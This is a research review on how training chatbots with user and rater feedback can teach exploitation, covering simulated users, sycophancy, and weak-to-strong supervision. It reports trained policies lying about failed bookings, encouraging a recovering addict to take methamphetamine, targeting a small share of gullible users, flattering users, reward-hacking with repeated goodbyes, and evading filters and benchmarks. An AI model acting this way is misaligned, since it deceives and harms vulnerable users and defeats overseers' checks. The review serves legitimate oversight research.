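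Some strategies learned with unrealistic simulated users carry over to real ones. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to ask questions before writing a description for an image generator. The simulated user answered from a complete description of the desired image, and the reward was the share of missing details that the model recovered. In a preregistered study with 76 people, the trained model helped them match reference images more closely with fewer questions. The model needed users only to answer factual questions, which simulators do well, and it gained nothing by winning their approval. To carry over, an exploit that depends on users' patience, trust or mood needs a simulator that reproduces those accurately.

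The second inference is that training can't discover a weakness that the simulator lacks. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) illustrates this with WildChat conversations in which the assistant had endorsed or challenged a user's opinion. It compares the real user's next message with one from a GPT-based simulator. Language models judged whether the assistant was right and whether the user objected. The results below are for the cases where the user's opinion was judged wrong.

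| Assistant's reply to a mistaken user | Real users who objected | Simulated users who objected |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses the mistake | 12.2% | 58.1% |
| Challenges the mistake | 19.3% | 21.1% |

A policy rewarded for avoiding objections would learn to endorse mistakes if it trained on the real users and to correct them if it trained on the simulated ones. An experiment with this simulator could therefore wrongly reassure its designers that the policy does not become sycophantic. The simulator often disputed the claim it was supposed to believe, apparently because it used knowledge that the user lacked. Telling it to use only knowledge that the user had shown reduced its rate of objection to endorsed mistakes from 57% to 41% in a separate sample, still far above the human rate.

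The endorsed and challenged users were different people with different opinions, so the comparison is not an experiment, and the difference between the two human groups is only seven points. Simulators also vary, and two Claude models came closer to real users in how much more they objected to a challenge than to an endorsement. But they too objected more when they judged the assistant wrong.

Models and people may also differ in what persuades them. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) found only slight agreement between them about which arguments are persuasive (0.08 to 0.18, corrected for chance). Assertive language and novel content swayed people more, while formatting and staying on topic swayed models more. A policy trained on a model's changes of mind would be less likely to learn the assertive tone that hid errors from the workers in Hosking and colleagues'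 study.

Researchers can write a weakness into a simulator's prompt, as Williams and colleagues did with users who reward manipulation, but only one they already suspect. Fine-tuning on real conversations might add weaknesses that nobody has listed. However, Suh and colleagues point out that a changing policy can steer conversations away from anything in the human data. The simulator's replies then become unreliable, and the policy may exploit them. Suh and colleagues suggest starting from real conversations and simulating only a few turns. That would keep the simulator close to its data but miss any strategy that takes many turns to work, including slow manipulation.

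## Does a varied population of users protect against exploitation?

Variety among users protects them if their errors differ and the policy has to give everyone the same answer. Neither condition is safe to assume for a chatbot, because most people seem to like hearing that they are right, and a chatbot usually has some information about the person it is answering. In simulations, Williams and colleagues found that a policy can use such information to pick out a small group of users who reward bad advice, and give bad advice only to them. Evidence from real users shows models exploiting tastes that many people share, but so far it doesn't show them learning to target a small group.

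### Training on simulated feedback

The policy in the main experiments was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to avoid harmful answers. In each round, it talked to new simulated users. Another language model, prompted to take the user's side, rated each reply from 1 to 10. Williams and colleagues counted the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, and discarded the rest. They then trained the policy towards the replies with a thumbs up and away from those with a thumbs down, and began the next round with the updated policy. Their training method, KTO, needs only single replies marked good or bad, which suits user feedback because companies rarely get two rated answers to the same message.

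They built four settings:

- In the therapy setting, users described a temptation such as gambling, theft or drug use.
- In the booking setting, the booking tool always failed, and only the chatbot could see the error message.
- In the advice setting, users wondered whether to try something risky, and the simulation gave them a good experience if they did.
- In the political setting, users asked questions that revealed their views.

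At first every user was "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Within a few rounds the policy encouraged users' worst plans, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the risks of harmful choices and agreed with extreme opinions. It told a pharmacist with a gambling habit that selling medicine from the pharmacy would be a kind of temporary loan. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful after this training.

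A mixed population would offer little protection in the booking and political settings. No user can see the booking error, so the same lie works on everyone. Users disagree with each other about politics, but the policy can infer each user's opinion from the question and agree with it. But in the therapy setting, many people with a gambling problem would prefer honest advice to encouragement, so Williams and colleagues used it to test what happens when only a few users are gameable.

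### A gameable 2%

Each user in the therapy setting came with notes that the chatbot had supposedly kept from earlier sessions. The notes described gameable users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, such as someone who treats its words as absolute truth, and described non-gameable users as independent. The model that supplied the ratings had matching instructions. In conversations about overspending, it played either a gameable user who wanted the chatbot to approve of the spending or a non-gameable user who wanted to hear the opposite.

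When only 2% of users were gameable, the policy still learned to encourage their harmful plans, while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. In a post about the experiment, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs*, the researchers report that gameable users received almost the same amount of harmful behaviour at each fraction they tried. They suggest that the number of examples matters more than their share of the data, just as a language model can learn about Paris without 5% of its training text being about Paris.

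The policy's behaviour depended on the notes. In one comparison, a restaurant owner who had stopped taking methamphetamine three days earlier asked whether a small dose would help him through the week. A policy trained with 10% gameable users told him to take it when his notes described dependence on the chatbot. When Williams and colleagues replaced only that description with a willingness to examine his addiction, the policy suggested exercise or meditation.

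The rule for choosing training examples may have given the minority of gameable users extra influence. In the published algorithm, only the top 6.25% of conversations count as positive. If gameable users gave the highest ratings, they could supply nearly a third of the positive examples while making up 2% of the population. Real feedback could have a similar effect if the users who rate replies are unusual.

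### Attempted remedies

Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety data into each round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the total, but it improved the policy's scores on standard tests, which made the remaining problem harder to notice.

GPT-4o-mini also read the conversations and removed harmful ones before training. The versions tested were a yes-or-no question, a long list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the policy stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of booking at all, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter missed much of this, although its instructions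 stated that users couldn't see the error.

In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the openly harmful conversations, but the policy still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. The researchers suggest that the policy picked up small rating differences between fairly harmless replies and extrapolated from them. If so, removing the worst examples is not enough, because a slight but consistent preference for the worse of two acceptable replies can also teach harmful behaviour.

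Standard tests also failed to reveal the targeting. On benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language, the policy trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as the original model. This is unsurprising, because the test questions didn't contain the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour. To detect it, a developer would have to test the policy on conversations like those it was trained on, and check the results separately for users it might treat differently.

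### How strong the cues need to be

Williams and colleagues' argument requires only that a small minority of real users behave like the gameable simulated users, and they give several reasons to expect this. People like having their views confirmed, often rate a reply before its consequences arrive, and can't see everything the chatbot has done. A few may deliberately reward misbehaviour. The researchers concede that some details are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails, and say they wanted to show what can happen, not how often.

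Gullible users plausibly exist, but a policy must also recognise them to target them, and the simulation made that unusually easy. The notes made it almost explicit which users were gullible, and the ratings followed the notes exactly. Real users' profiles rarely show that they are gullible, and gullible people don't all want the same answer.

The researchers anticipated part of this objection and ran four more experiments without the description of gullibility. Half of the users in each experiment were gameable.

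| What distinguished gameable users | Result |
|---|---|
| Clear hints in their first message | The policy learned to target them faster than from the notes |
| Faint hints in their first message | It struggled in conversations of one turn but not of two |
| A liking for red, where other users liked blue | It learned to target them faster than from the notes |
| Nothing until the conversation was under way | 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, and 20% of those with others |

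These results show that the cue doesn't have to mention gullibility. The favorite-color result is particularly useful because the policy can't have relied on prior knowledge that people who like red are easy to manipulate. But color identified gameable users perfectly, and a half-gameable population is a much easier target than one that is 2% gameable.

A little algebra shows why. Suppose a share *v* of users is gameable, and a cue is *k* times as common among them as among everyone else. Giving harmful advice to a user who shows the cue gains a rating of *G* if the user is gameable and loses *L* if not. It pays on average when

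$$k\,\frac{v}{1-v} > \frac{L}{G}$$

If the gain and the loss are equal, a cue needs to be only slightly more common among gameable users than among others when *v* is 50%, but more than 49 times as common when *v* is 2%.

In the last experiment in the table, the policy gave harmful replies 3.75 times as often to gameable users as to others. At the same rates in a population with 2% gameable users, it would give harmful replies to about 13 other users for every gameable one. Most of those other users would mark it down, so it would presumably learn to avoid such replies. Williams and colleagues likewise expect the rates to depend on the share of gameable users. Their point about the number of examples concerns whether the policy can learn a cue, but the share still affects whether acting on a weak cue earns more reward.

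A factor of 49 is possible in real text because the factors from independent cues multiply. Three such cues, each four times as common among gameable users, together give a factor of 64. A long conversation or a stored profile may give a chatbot many more than three.

Some real users also reveal a great deal. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as several personal crises at once. The category that most closely matches the simulated trait of overdependence, moderate or severe reliance on the chatbot, contained 3,850 conversations, or about one in 390. Some users told Claude they couldn't think for themselves, or asked for instructions before almost every action. In other conversations, users said Claude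 knew better than they did.

The cue is strong for these people almost by definition, since a classifier could find them from a single conversation. It is less clear whether they reward bad advice. Sharma and colleagues looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average in each of three categories: conversations where Claude might have distorted the user's beliefs, made moral judgments on the user's behalf, or taken over decisions that should reflect the user's own values.

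Ratings depended on whether people had noticed the harm. They were above average in conversations where users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average where users had acted on the chatbot's advice or judgments and often regretted it. The shoppers in Liang and colleagues' study also gave high ratings until they learned what they had bought.

This evidence supports the assumption that some users reward harmful replies, but it is not experimental. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. The people who asked for decisions or validation may have been pleased to get what they asked for. The study also doesn't compare ratings from dependent users with ratings from everyone else, so it can't show that dependent users are the ones who reward harm.

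### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data.

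Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also thinks the thumbs data probably made the shift worse, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI's earlier *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither explanation rests on a published experiment that removes the thumbs signal and repeats the training, so we don't know how much of the shift that signal caused.

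Before the release, a small number of ChatGPT users tried the new version and, judging by their feedback, liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' feedback. None of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy. The variety of its users did not protect it, because many of them shared a preference for agreeable answers.

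The sycophancy in OpenAI's model looks like exploitation of an average bias. OpenAI describes a general change in the model's behaviour and gives no breakdown by type of user. It says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Memory can supply the sort of personal information that a model would need to target particular users. A general change is also easier to catch than a targeted one. OpenAI noticed this change within days, partly from users' reactions, but a model that flattered only 2% of users might have attracted much less attention.

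### Meta's heart reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest experiment with real feedback. Users of Meta's chatbot can attach a heart, called a Love reaction, to a reply, and they do so for about one reply in a thousand. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get a heart, using a million replies, a tenth of which had received one. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, but different weights on the predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

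| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

Satisfied users often leave a heart when they end a conversation, so in the training data replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The policy learned to say goodbye whether or not the user was satisfied. At the highest weight, it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Han and colleagues call the repeated goodbyes reward hacking, and the behavior is a good example of exploitation with real users. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

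The goodbyes can't explain much of the 28% increase, though. They appeared in about two more replies per hundred, so even if each extra goodbye doubled the chance of a heart, as the training data would suggest, the total would rise by only about 2%. The rest probably came from a more cheerful tone, which Han and colleagues found both by reading replies and by measuring sentiment with software. Whether that counts as exploitation depends on whether the replies served users better. The lower helpfulness scores suggest that some did not. However, those scores came from another reward model, and the researchers attribute the drop partly to splitting the same amount of training among more goals.

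Hearts were also rare, so a 28% increase means 128 hearts per 100,000 replies instead of 100. The other 99.9% of replies got no heart in either case, so the experiment shows little about what most users thought. Yet hearts, which were most common in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, helped set the tone for everybody. This is nearly the opposite of what Williams and colleagues predicted, because the policy applied a pattern from a few conversations to a large population instead of reserving it for those who liked it.

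Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, which hints at a more selective effect. The reward model's input included up to ten turns of conversation, so it could in principle have learned that some users respond better to warmth than others, and the policy could have adapted. But people in such conversations may just use hearts more readily when any chatbot becomes more cheerful. Han and colleagues report results by type of conversation, not by type of user, and don't measure whether vulnerable people received worse advice.

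### How people rate flattery

If exploitation of a shared bias explains the GPT-4o episode, ordinary people should also prefer flattering answers in controlled experiments. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), crowdworkers compared answers that endorsed a user's misconception with answers that corrected it helpfully. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model used for the now outdated Claude 2 scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. The crowdworkers had no internet access and were judging somebody else's mistake, so their errors show that they found a false argument convincing, not that they enjoyed being flattered.

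Later experiments put people in the position of someone receiving advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two of them, and the version published in *Science* in 2026 added a third, bringing the total to 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Half got a version that took their side, and the rest got one that didn't.

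People rated the flattering chatbot's answers about 9% higher in quality (9% to 15% across the three experiments) and were 13% more willing to use it again. They were also more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends. The comparison chatbot disapproved of what they had done, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The results therefore don't show how flattery compares with tactful disagreement.

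The difference in ratings was modest, at 0.46 points on a seven-point scale. The reported uncertainty suggests that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If so, a randomly chosen person who had talked to the flattering chatbot would give a higher rating than one who had talked to the other chatbot about 59% of the time. That is close to the 60% preference in the earlier invented example, which was enough to make wrong answers much more common after training.

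Most people also seemed to share the preference for flattery, which is the best evidence for an average bias. The strength of this preference did not differ significantly with age, personality, attitudes to AI or other traits. Cheng and colleagues conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible, not only people who are already vulnerable.

The study is weak evidence against the existence of a small group with a much stronger bias. If we split the 800 people in half, a difference in preference between the halves would have to be about 0.4 points to be statistically significant, so the preference could be more than twice as strong in one half as in the other without the study detecting the difference. A 2% minority would be 16 people, and an unusual preference among them would barely affect the results.

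### Users and paid annotators

Paid annotators usually judge conversations between a model and someone else, so the model has no information about them. As Williams and colleagues point out, it can then exploit only weaknesses that are common among annotators. User feedback comes from the person in the conversation, and the model has that person's messages and stored profile before it answers. The distinction is less sharp when annotators chat with the model themselves, as those for HH-RLHF did, because their messages also reveal something about them.

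Users also have a personal interest in the answer. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared three datasets of people's choices between replies. A language model judged how strongly each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows how often people chose the reply that agreed more with the user, minus how often they chose the other.

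| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | False claims about morality or relationships | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +23.4 | +7.8 | +16.3 |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 | +3.4 | +12.5 | +2.9 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 | +1.0 | +1.8 |

The overall preference for agreement was small, and much of it concerned valid claims, where agreement is appropriate. But real users favored agreement most where it could do harm. When a claim about morality or relationships was invalid, they chose the more agreeable reply far more often than the less agreeable one, while the Community Alignment annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable one. Users' preference for agreement also grew with the stakes, while the HH-RLHF crowdworkers' preference shrank.

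The datasets contain different questions and replies from different models, so the type of rater may not explain all of this. In Chatbot Arena, the two replies usually came from different models, so the more agreeable one may also have been better in other ways. Still, studies of exploitation that use only paid annotators could underestimate how much users reward agreement with their own mistakes.

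Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a stronger preference for agreement when users showed little openness to being contradicted. A policy can detect that openness in the user's message and could use it to target users. Real preference data therefore contain a cue that predicts who will reward agreement, as the simulations assumed. However, the cue marks a common attitude rather than a rare vulnerability.

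Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgment, generated 32 replies to each, and chose the best with an Anthropic reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Choosing from more replies did little to change how often the chosen reply was harmful, even though users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had favored such conversations. Training a reward model on more than raw user reactions may therefore weaken the incentive to produce harmful replies. But the average could hide opposite effects for different users, and the researchers found that their language-model grader was inconsistent.

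### Looking for targeting in real chatbots

A chatbot can treat vulnerable people worse without having learned to target them. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* tested nine chatbots in 810 conversations with simulated users, some with conditions such as depression, mania or psychosis. The chatbots behaved in more concerning ways with these users than with healthy ones. But this difference could arise even if a chatbot agreed equally with everyone, because the same agreement does more harm to a user with delusions than to one who wants help with a recipe. The study also doesn't trace the difference to training on feedback.

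User profiles raise a similar problem. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a description of the user just before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by about seven percentage points. This shows that models respond to personal information, but agreement also rose when the researchers added a past conversation with a different person. Part of the effect therefore seems to come from having any personal context rather than from recognising a particular weakness.

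Researchers could test whether real feedback teaches a model to target dependent users by combining Meta's comparison with Williams and colleagues' restaurant-owner test. They would take two versions of a model that differ only in whether they were trained on user feedback, and give both the same requests for advice, once with signs that the user depends on the chatbot and once without. If feedback training made replies more agreeable by the same amount in both cases, the model would have learned to exploit a bias that users share. If it made replies worse mainly when the signs of dependence were present, the model would have learned to target those users. A company could run this test on written cases, without exposing any vulnerable person to the answers.

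## Which conclusions hold when the model is more capable than its raters?

In a planted-bias experiment, the researcher knows exactly where the annotator goes wrong, and the policy has to learn it. With human raters, a very capable policy may instead be able to predict mistakes that neither the raters nor the developers know about, because it has learned from an enormous amount of human writing and then from many verdicts.

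Suppose a policy knows the right answer to every yes-or-no question, and its rater approves the wrong answer to 5% of them. Always giving the right answer gets approval 95% of the time. A wrong answer improves the policy's chance of approval only when the rater is more likely to approve it than the right one. A policy that can't tell which questions those are does best by always telling the truth, while one that can identify all of them can get approval every time by answering those questions wrongly. A stronger policy can therefore exploit a rater that a weaker one can't.

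When the model is more capable than its raters, experiments with scripted annotators might understate the danger from rater errors, because they test only the errors that researchers planted and a stronger policy could find others. They might also overstate it. A strong model may already understand a task so well that flawed verdicts only steer it towards the right behaviour, without teaching it the flaws. Much depends on whether the truth or the rater's verdict is easier for the model to learn.

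### A weak model in place of a human supervisor

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested the more hopeful possibility. They wanted to know how people could supervise superhuman models, which did not exist, so they had a small language model supervise a large one. They trained the small model on correct labels, let it label new examples, and trained the large model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels, which gives a ceiling. The result is the share of the performance gap that the large model, or student, recovers:

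$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 90%, a student that reaches 75% has recovered half the gap. A student that copied all of the supervisor's mistakes would recover none of it.

On 22 language datasets, GPT-4 was trained on labels from a model roughly as capable as GPT-2. It typically recovered about half the gap between that model's performance and GPT-4's when trained on correct labels. Adding a training term that rewarded confident predictions, even when they contradicted the weaker model's labels, raised this to nearly 80%. Models trained on a weaker model's labels did much worse at predicting which ChatGPT answers people preferred, the task closest to RLHF. The best result on that task was 30% to 40% of the gap, and it required using correct labels to decide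 when to stop training.

Burns and colleagues describe two differences between supervision by a small model and supervision by a human, and both could make their results too optimistic. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, so they may copy human mistakes more readily than GPT-4 copied those of small models, which it had no particular practice at predicting. The larger students in the experiments copied their supervisors' mistakes less than the smaller ones did. Second, the students' training text came from people, so it already included human-level work on many of these tasks. A superhuman model won't have seen superhuman work in the same way, so its abilities may be harder to draw out with weak labels.

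The experiments also didn't test exploitation. The students classified fixed examples, and nobody then trained a policy against the resulting reward models, which Burns and colleagues list as future work. Even a reward model that has recovered most of the performance gap still makes some mistakes that a policy could exploit.

### Errors that a strong model can imitate

An appendix to the same paper describes an experiment in which the student could easily imitate the supervisor. Burns and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the lists of numbers that a mid-sized model used to represent science questions. The supervisor used only the first part of each list and the student used all of it, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly by ignoring the rest.

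| Supervisor's errors | What the student learned |
|---|---|
| Errors the student can imitate perfectly | It hardly improved on the supervisor and copied many of its errors |
| Random flips at the same error rate | It became much more accurate than its labels |
| Random flips added to errors it can imitate | It removed the flips and ended up about as accurate as the original supervisor |

The mixture of random and systematic errors is the most realistic case, since people make both. More capacity made the student less affected by the random errors but not by the systematic ones.

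The researchers also changed which labels were wrong while keeping the error rate fixed, for instance by flipping the labels of the longest questions. The student's improvement over its labels varied widely between these versions. It very quickly learned the rule that the longest questions had flipped labels. When the errors were a small model's natural mistakes, students often did better than that supervisor at first but later began to copy its mistakes, so whether a student outperforms its supervisor can depend on when training stops.

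In the most extreme version, each question came with a sentence that stated the supervisor's label as an opinion and asked what the student thought. The share of the gap recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, or from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the extra confidence term. Real users often state their opinions in the same way, which makes their verdicts equally easy for a chatbot to predict.

An experiment that plants a bonus for a certain word may exaggerate how readily a model learns people's messier errors, because such a bonus is about as easy to imitate as an error can be. But an error that looks messy to a researcher may be simple for a model that represents human opinions well. We can't learn from small policies which human errors a much stronger one would learn easily.

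### Errors that models share

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with 12 pairs of open models on 15 tasks. Supervisors averaged 79.2% accuracy, and students trained on correct labels averaged 86.3%. Students trained on the supervisors' labels averaged 82.5%, recovering a little under half the gap.

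On questions that the supervisor got wrong but a student trained on correct labels got right, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 72% of the time. Students gained most on tasks where their mistakes had little in common with the supervisor's (a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain, or −0.35 after allowing for differences in accuracy). This is mildly encouraging for human supervision, as long as people's mistakes differ from the model's and the model doesn't simply learn to predict people's mistakes.

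To measure similarity, Goel and colleagues compare how often two models agree with how often they would agree if their mistakes were unrelated:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{observed}} - c_{\text{expected}}}{1 - c_{\text{expected}}}$$

If two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they agree on 91%, κ is 0.5, and each model shares 55% of its mistakes with the other instead of 10%. If one of these models were the policy and the other judged it using only its own knowledge, the judge would miss more than half of the policy's mistakes.

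Nine language-model judges, working without an answer key, marked 39 models' answers to difficult questions. They gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a large Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Among 130 open models, mistakes overlapped more as accuracy rose, even between models from different developers. This is only a correlation. The measure of overlap also needs multiple-choice questions, so we don't know whether longer answers follow the same pattern.

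A language-model annotator is a poor guide to what a strong policy would learn from people, because it rewards the policy for mistakes that both models make and that many people might catch. With human raters, a capable policy can instead exploit questions where it has the right answer and the raters don't.

### People checking a better-informed model

Exploitation would matter less if people could reliably check a model that knows more than they do. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people who talked to an unreliable chatbot answered difficult questions better than the chatbot alone or people without it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias* and suggest that, on factual questions, people may simply have given their own answer when they knew it and trusted the chatbot when they didn't.

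The transcripts fit this account. On those questions, conversations that led to right answers averaged 4.5 human turns, compared with 5.6 for the others, and people did best when they didn't consult the chatbot at all. This isn't conclusive, because harder questions probably led to longer conversations. On reading questions about long stories, where prior knowledge didn't help, conversation length made no clear difference. Some of the benefit there may have come from real checking.

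The strategy becomes less useful as models improve. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions and accepts the model's answers to the rest, and the model is right 70% of the time whether or not the person knows the answer. Together they score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7, or 79%, nine points better than the model alone. If the model is right 95% of the time, the person adds only 1.5 points. In both cases, the person accepts every mistake the model makes on questions they can't answer, and a policy could repeat those mistakes without losing reward.

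Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments with questions that few participants could answer unaided, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the invented language Lojban. In the first, described in the extended version of *Confirmation Bias* (2025), 192 online workers each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, whose direct answers were right for exactly three of the four. The workers scored 55% alone and 71% after the conversation, while the model scored 75%. The half who first read the model's arguments for both answers scored 73% and the other half scored 69%, a difference that was not significant in the main analysis.

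Reading both arguments made people slower to accept the model's answer, and when the model was wrong, they were right more often. Overall, participants overcame a wrong answer in 72 of 192 cases. In 20 of these, GPT-3.5 had changed its answer during the conversation. In 40, the participant noticed a contradiction or pieced together the right answer from several replies. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions won't work on a model that is wrong but consistent.

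The main experiment gave people far better conditions. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers worked on 48 questions each. They read an answer from GPT-4, knowing it was usually right, then spent about 20 minutes per question checking it online without AI. Half of them also got a list of suggested research questions from GPT-4. Despite roughly 1,700 hours of research in total, neither group did better than GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time.

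| Group | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Read the model's answer and did research | 74% |
| The same, with research questions from the model | 73% |

The difference between the groups was not significant, though the first 67 participants did slightly worse with the suggested questions than without them. For questions GPT-4 had got wrong, domain experts judged that only 39% of the suggestions would lead a layperson towards the right answer.

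On average, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing research, even when it was wrong. Several said they had found nothing to contradict it. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. Some of the added confidence may have been reasonable, since failing to find an error is evidence that there isn't one if the searcher would probably have found it, but these participants often would have missed it. The research still had some value, because their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones.

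Both models date from 2023, so the accuracy figures are out of date, but a better model would make this kind of checking harder. Experts might also do better than these participants. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list five bottlenecks in supervising AI, including the limits of human expertise, limited attention and biased judgment.

A scripted annotator could easily reproduce the deferral strategy by grading answers correctly on a known list of topics and approving everything else. This flaw differs in kind from a bonus for style, and a policy could exploit it without any skill at persuasion.

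### How persuasive models are

A policy could also win approval by changing a rater's mind. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems were more persuasive than ordinary people, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world-championship debaters. The human experts could choose their issues and prepare in advance, and they competed for bonuses of £1,000. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to charity.

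Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from volume. When the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, coached experts could match it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on what people do as well as on their questionnaire answers.

These results show that AI systems can sway people in text conversations more effectively than skilled human persuaders can. They don't show that false arguments work as well as true ones. The participants also weren't rating answers for training or trying to work out whether each claim was true, and they weren't paid to spot errors, as Wen and colleagues' raters were. If the amount of information is what persuades people, a busy rater may be most vulnerable to long, dense answers. A program that applies a fixed rule doesn't get tired or run out of time, so it can't reproduce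 this vulnerability unless someone builds it in.

### Model and human judges of AI debates

Some researchers hope to help raters through debate, in which two models defend opposite answers and a less informed judge chooses between them. The usual baseline is consultancy, in which a single model defends an answer that is wrong half the time and the judge can question the model. Language models can also act as the judge, so these studies provide direct evidence of how well they replace people in judging a better-informed system.

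In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used both human and language-model judges. Versions of GPT-4 argued about science-fiction stories that the judges couldn't read, and software marked which quotations were genuine.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

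The language model put the three conditions in the same order as people did. But it was much easier to mislead in consultancy than people were, so debate's advantage over consultancy was 22 points with the model as judge, compared with 10 with human judges. The human judges were also a select group, since after a test phase, the researchers dropped nine of their 30 recruits.

Khan and colleagues then made the arguing models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one most likely to convince. The judge became less accurate as consultants grew more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters did. This matters for exploitation because the same pressure towards approval had opposite effects in the two formats. However, the judge in both cases was a language model. People resisted misleading consultants better in the comparison above, so their accuracy might fall more slowly,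 or only against stronger consultants.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, programming and questions about images, with language models as the only judges. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. Compared with a judge who had no help, debate clearly improved results when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't, but it helped little or not at all when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

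They also examined a more realistic version in which the consultant argues for the answer it would have given anyway. Wrong answers convinced the judges about as much as right ones, so training on their verdicts could reinforce the consultant's mistakes. Debate made judges better at spotting wrong answers but somewhat worse at accepting right ones. Kenton and colleagues say it is uncertain whether people could follow and judge a superhuman system's arguments. Recchia and colleagues say they know of no published test in which people judging a leading model that chooses its own answer did better with one of these methods than by simply consulting the model.

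*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest item-by-item comparison. In the study, 68 people, half of them skeptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, judged factual claims about the disease with help from GPT-4o. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancies. About half of the people who started with the right answer gave it up when a consultant argued against it. Consultants arguing for the right answer were more persuasive, changing the minds of 75% of those who had started out wrong.

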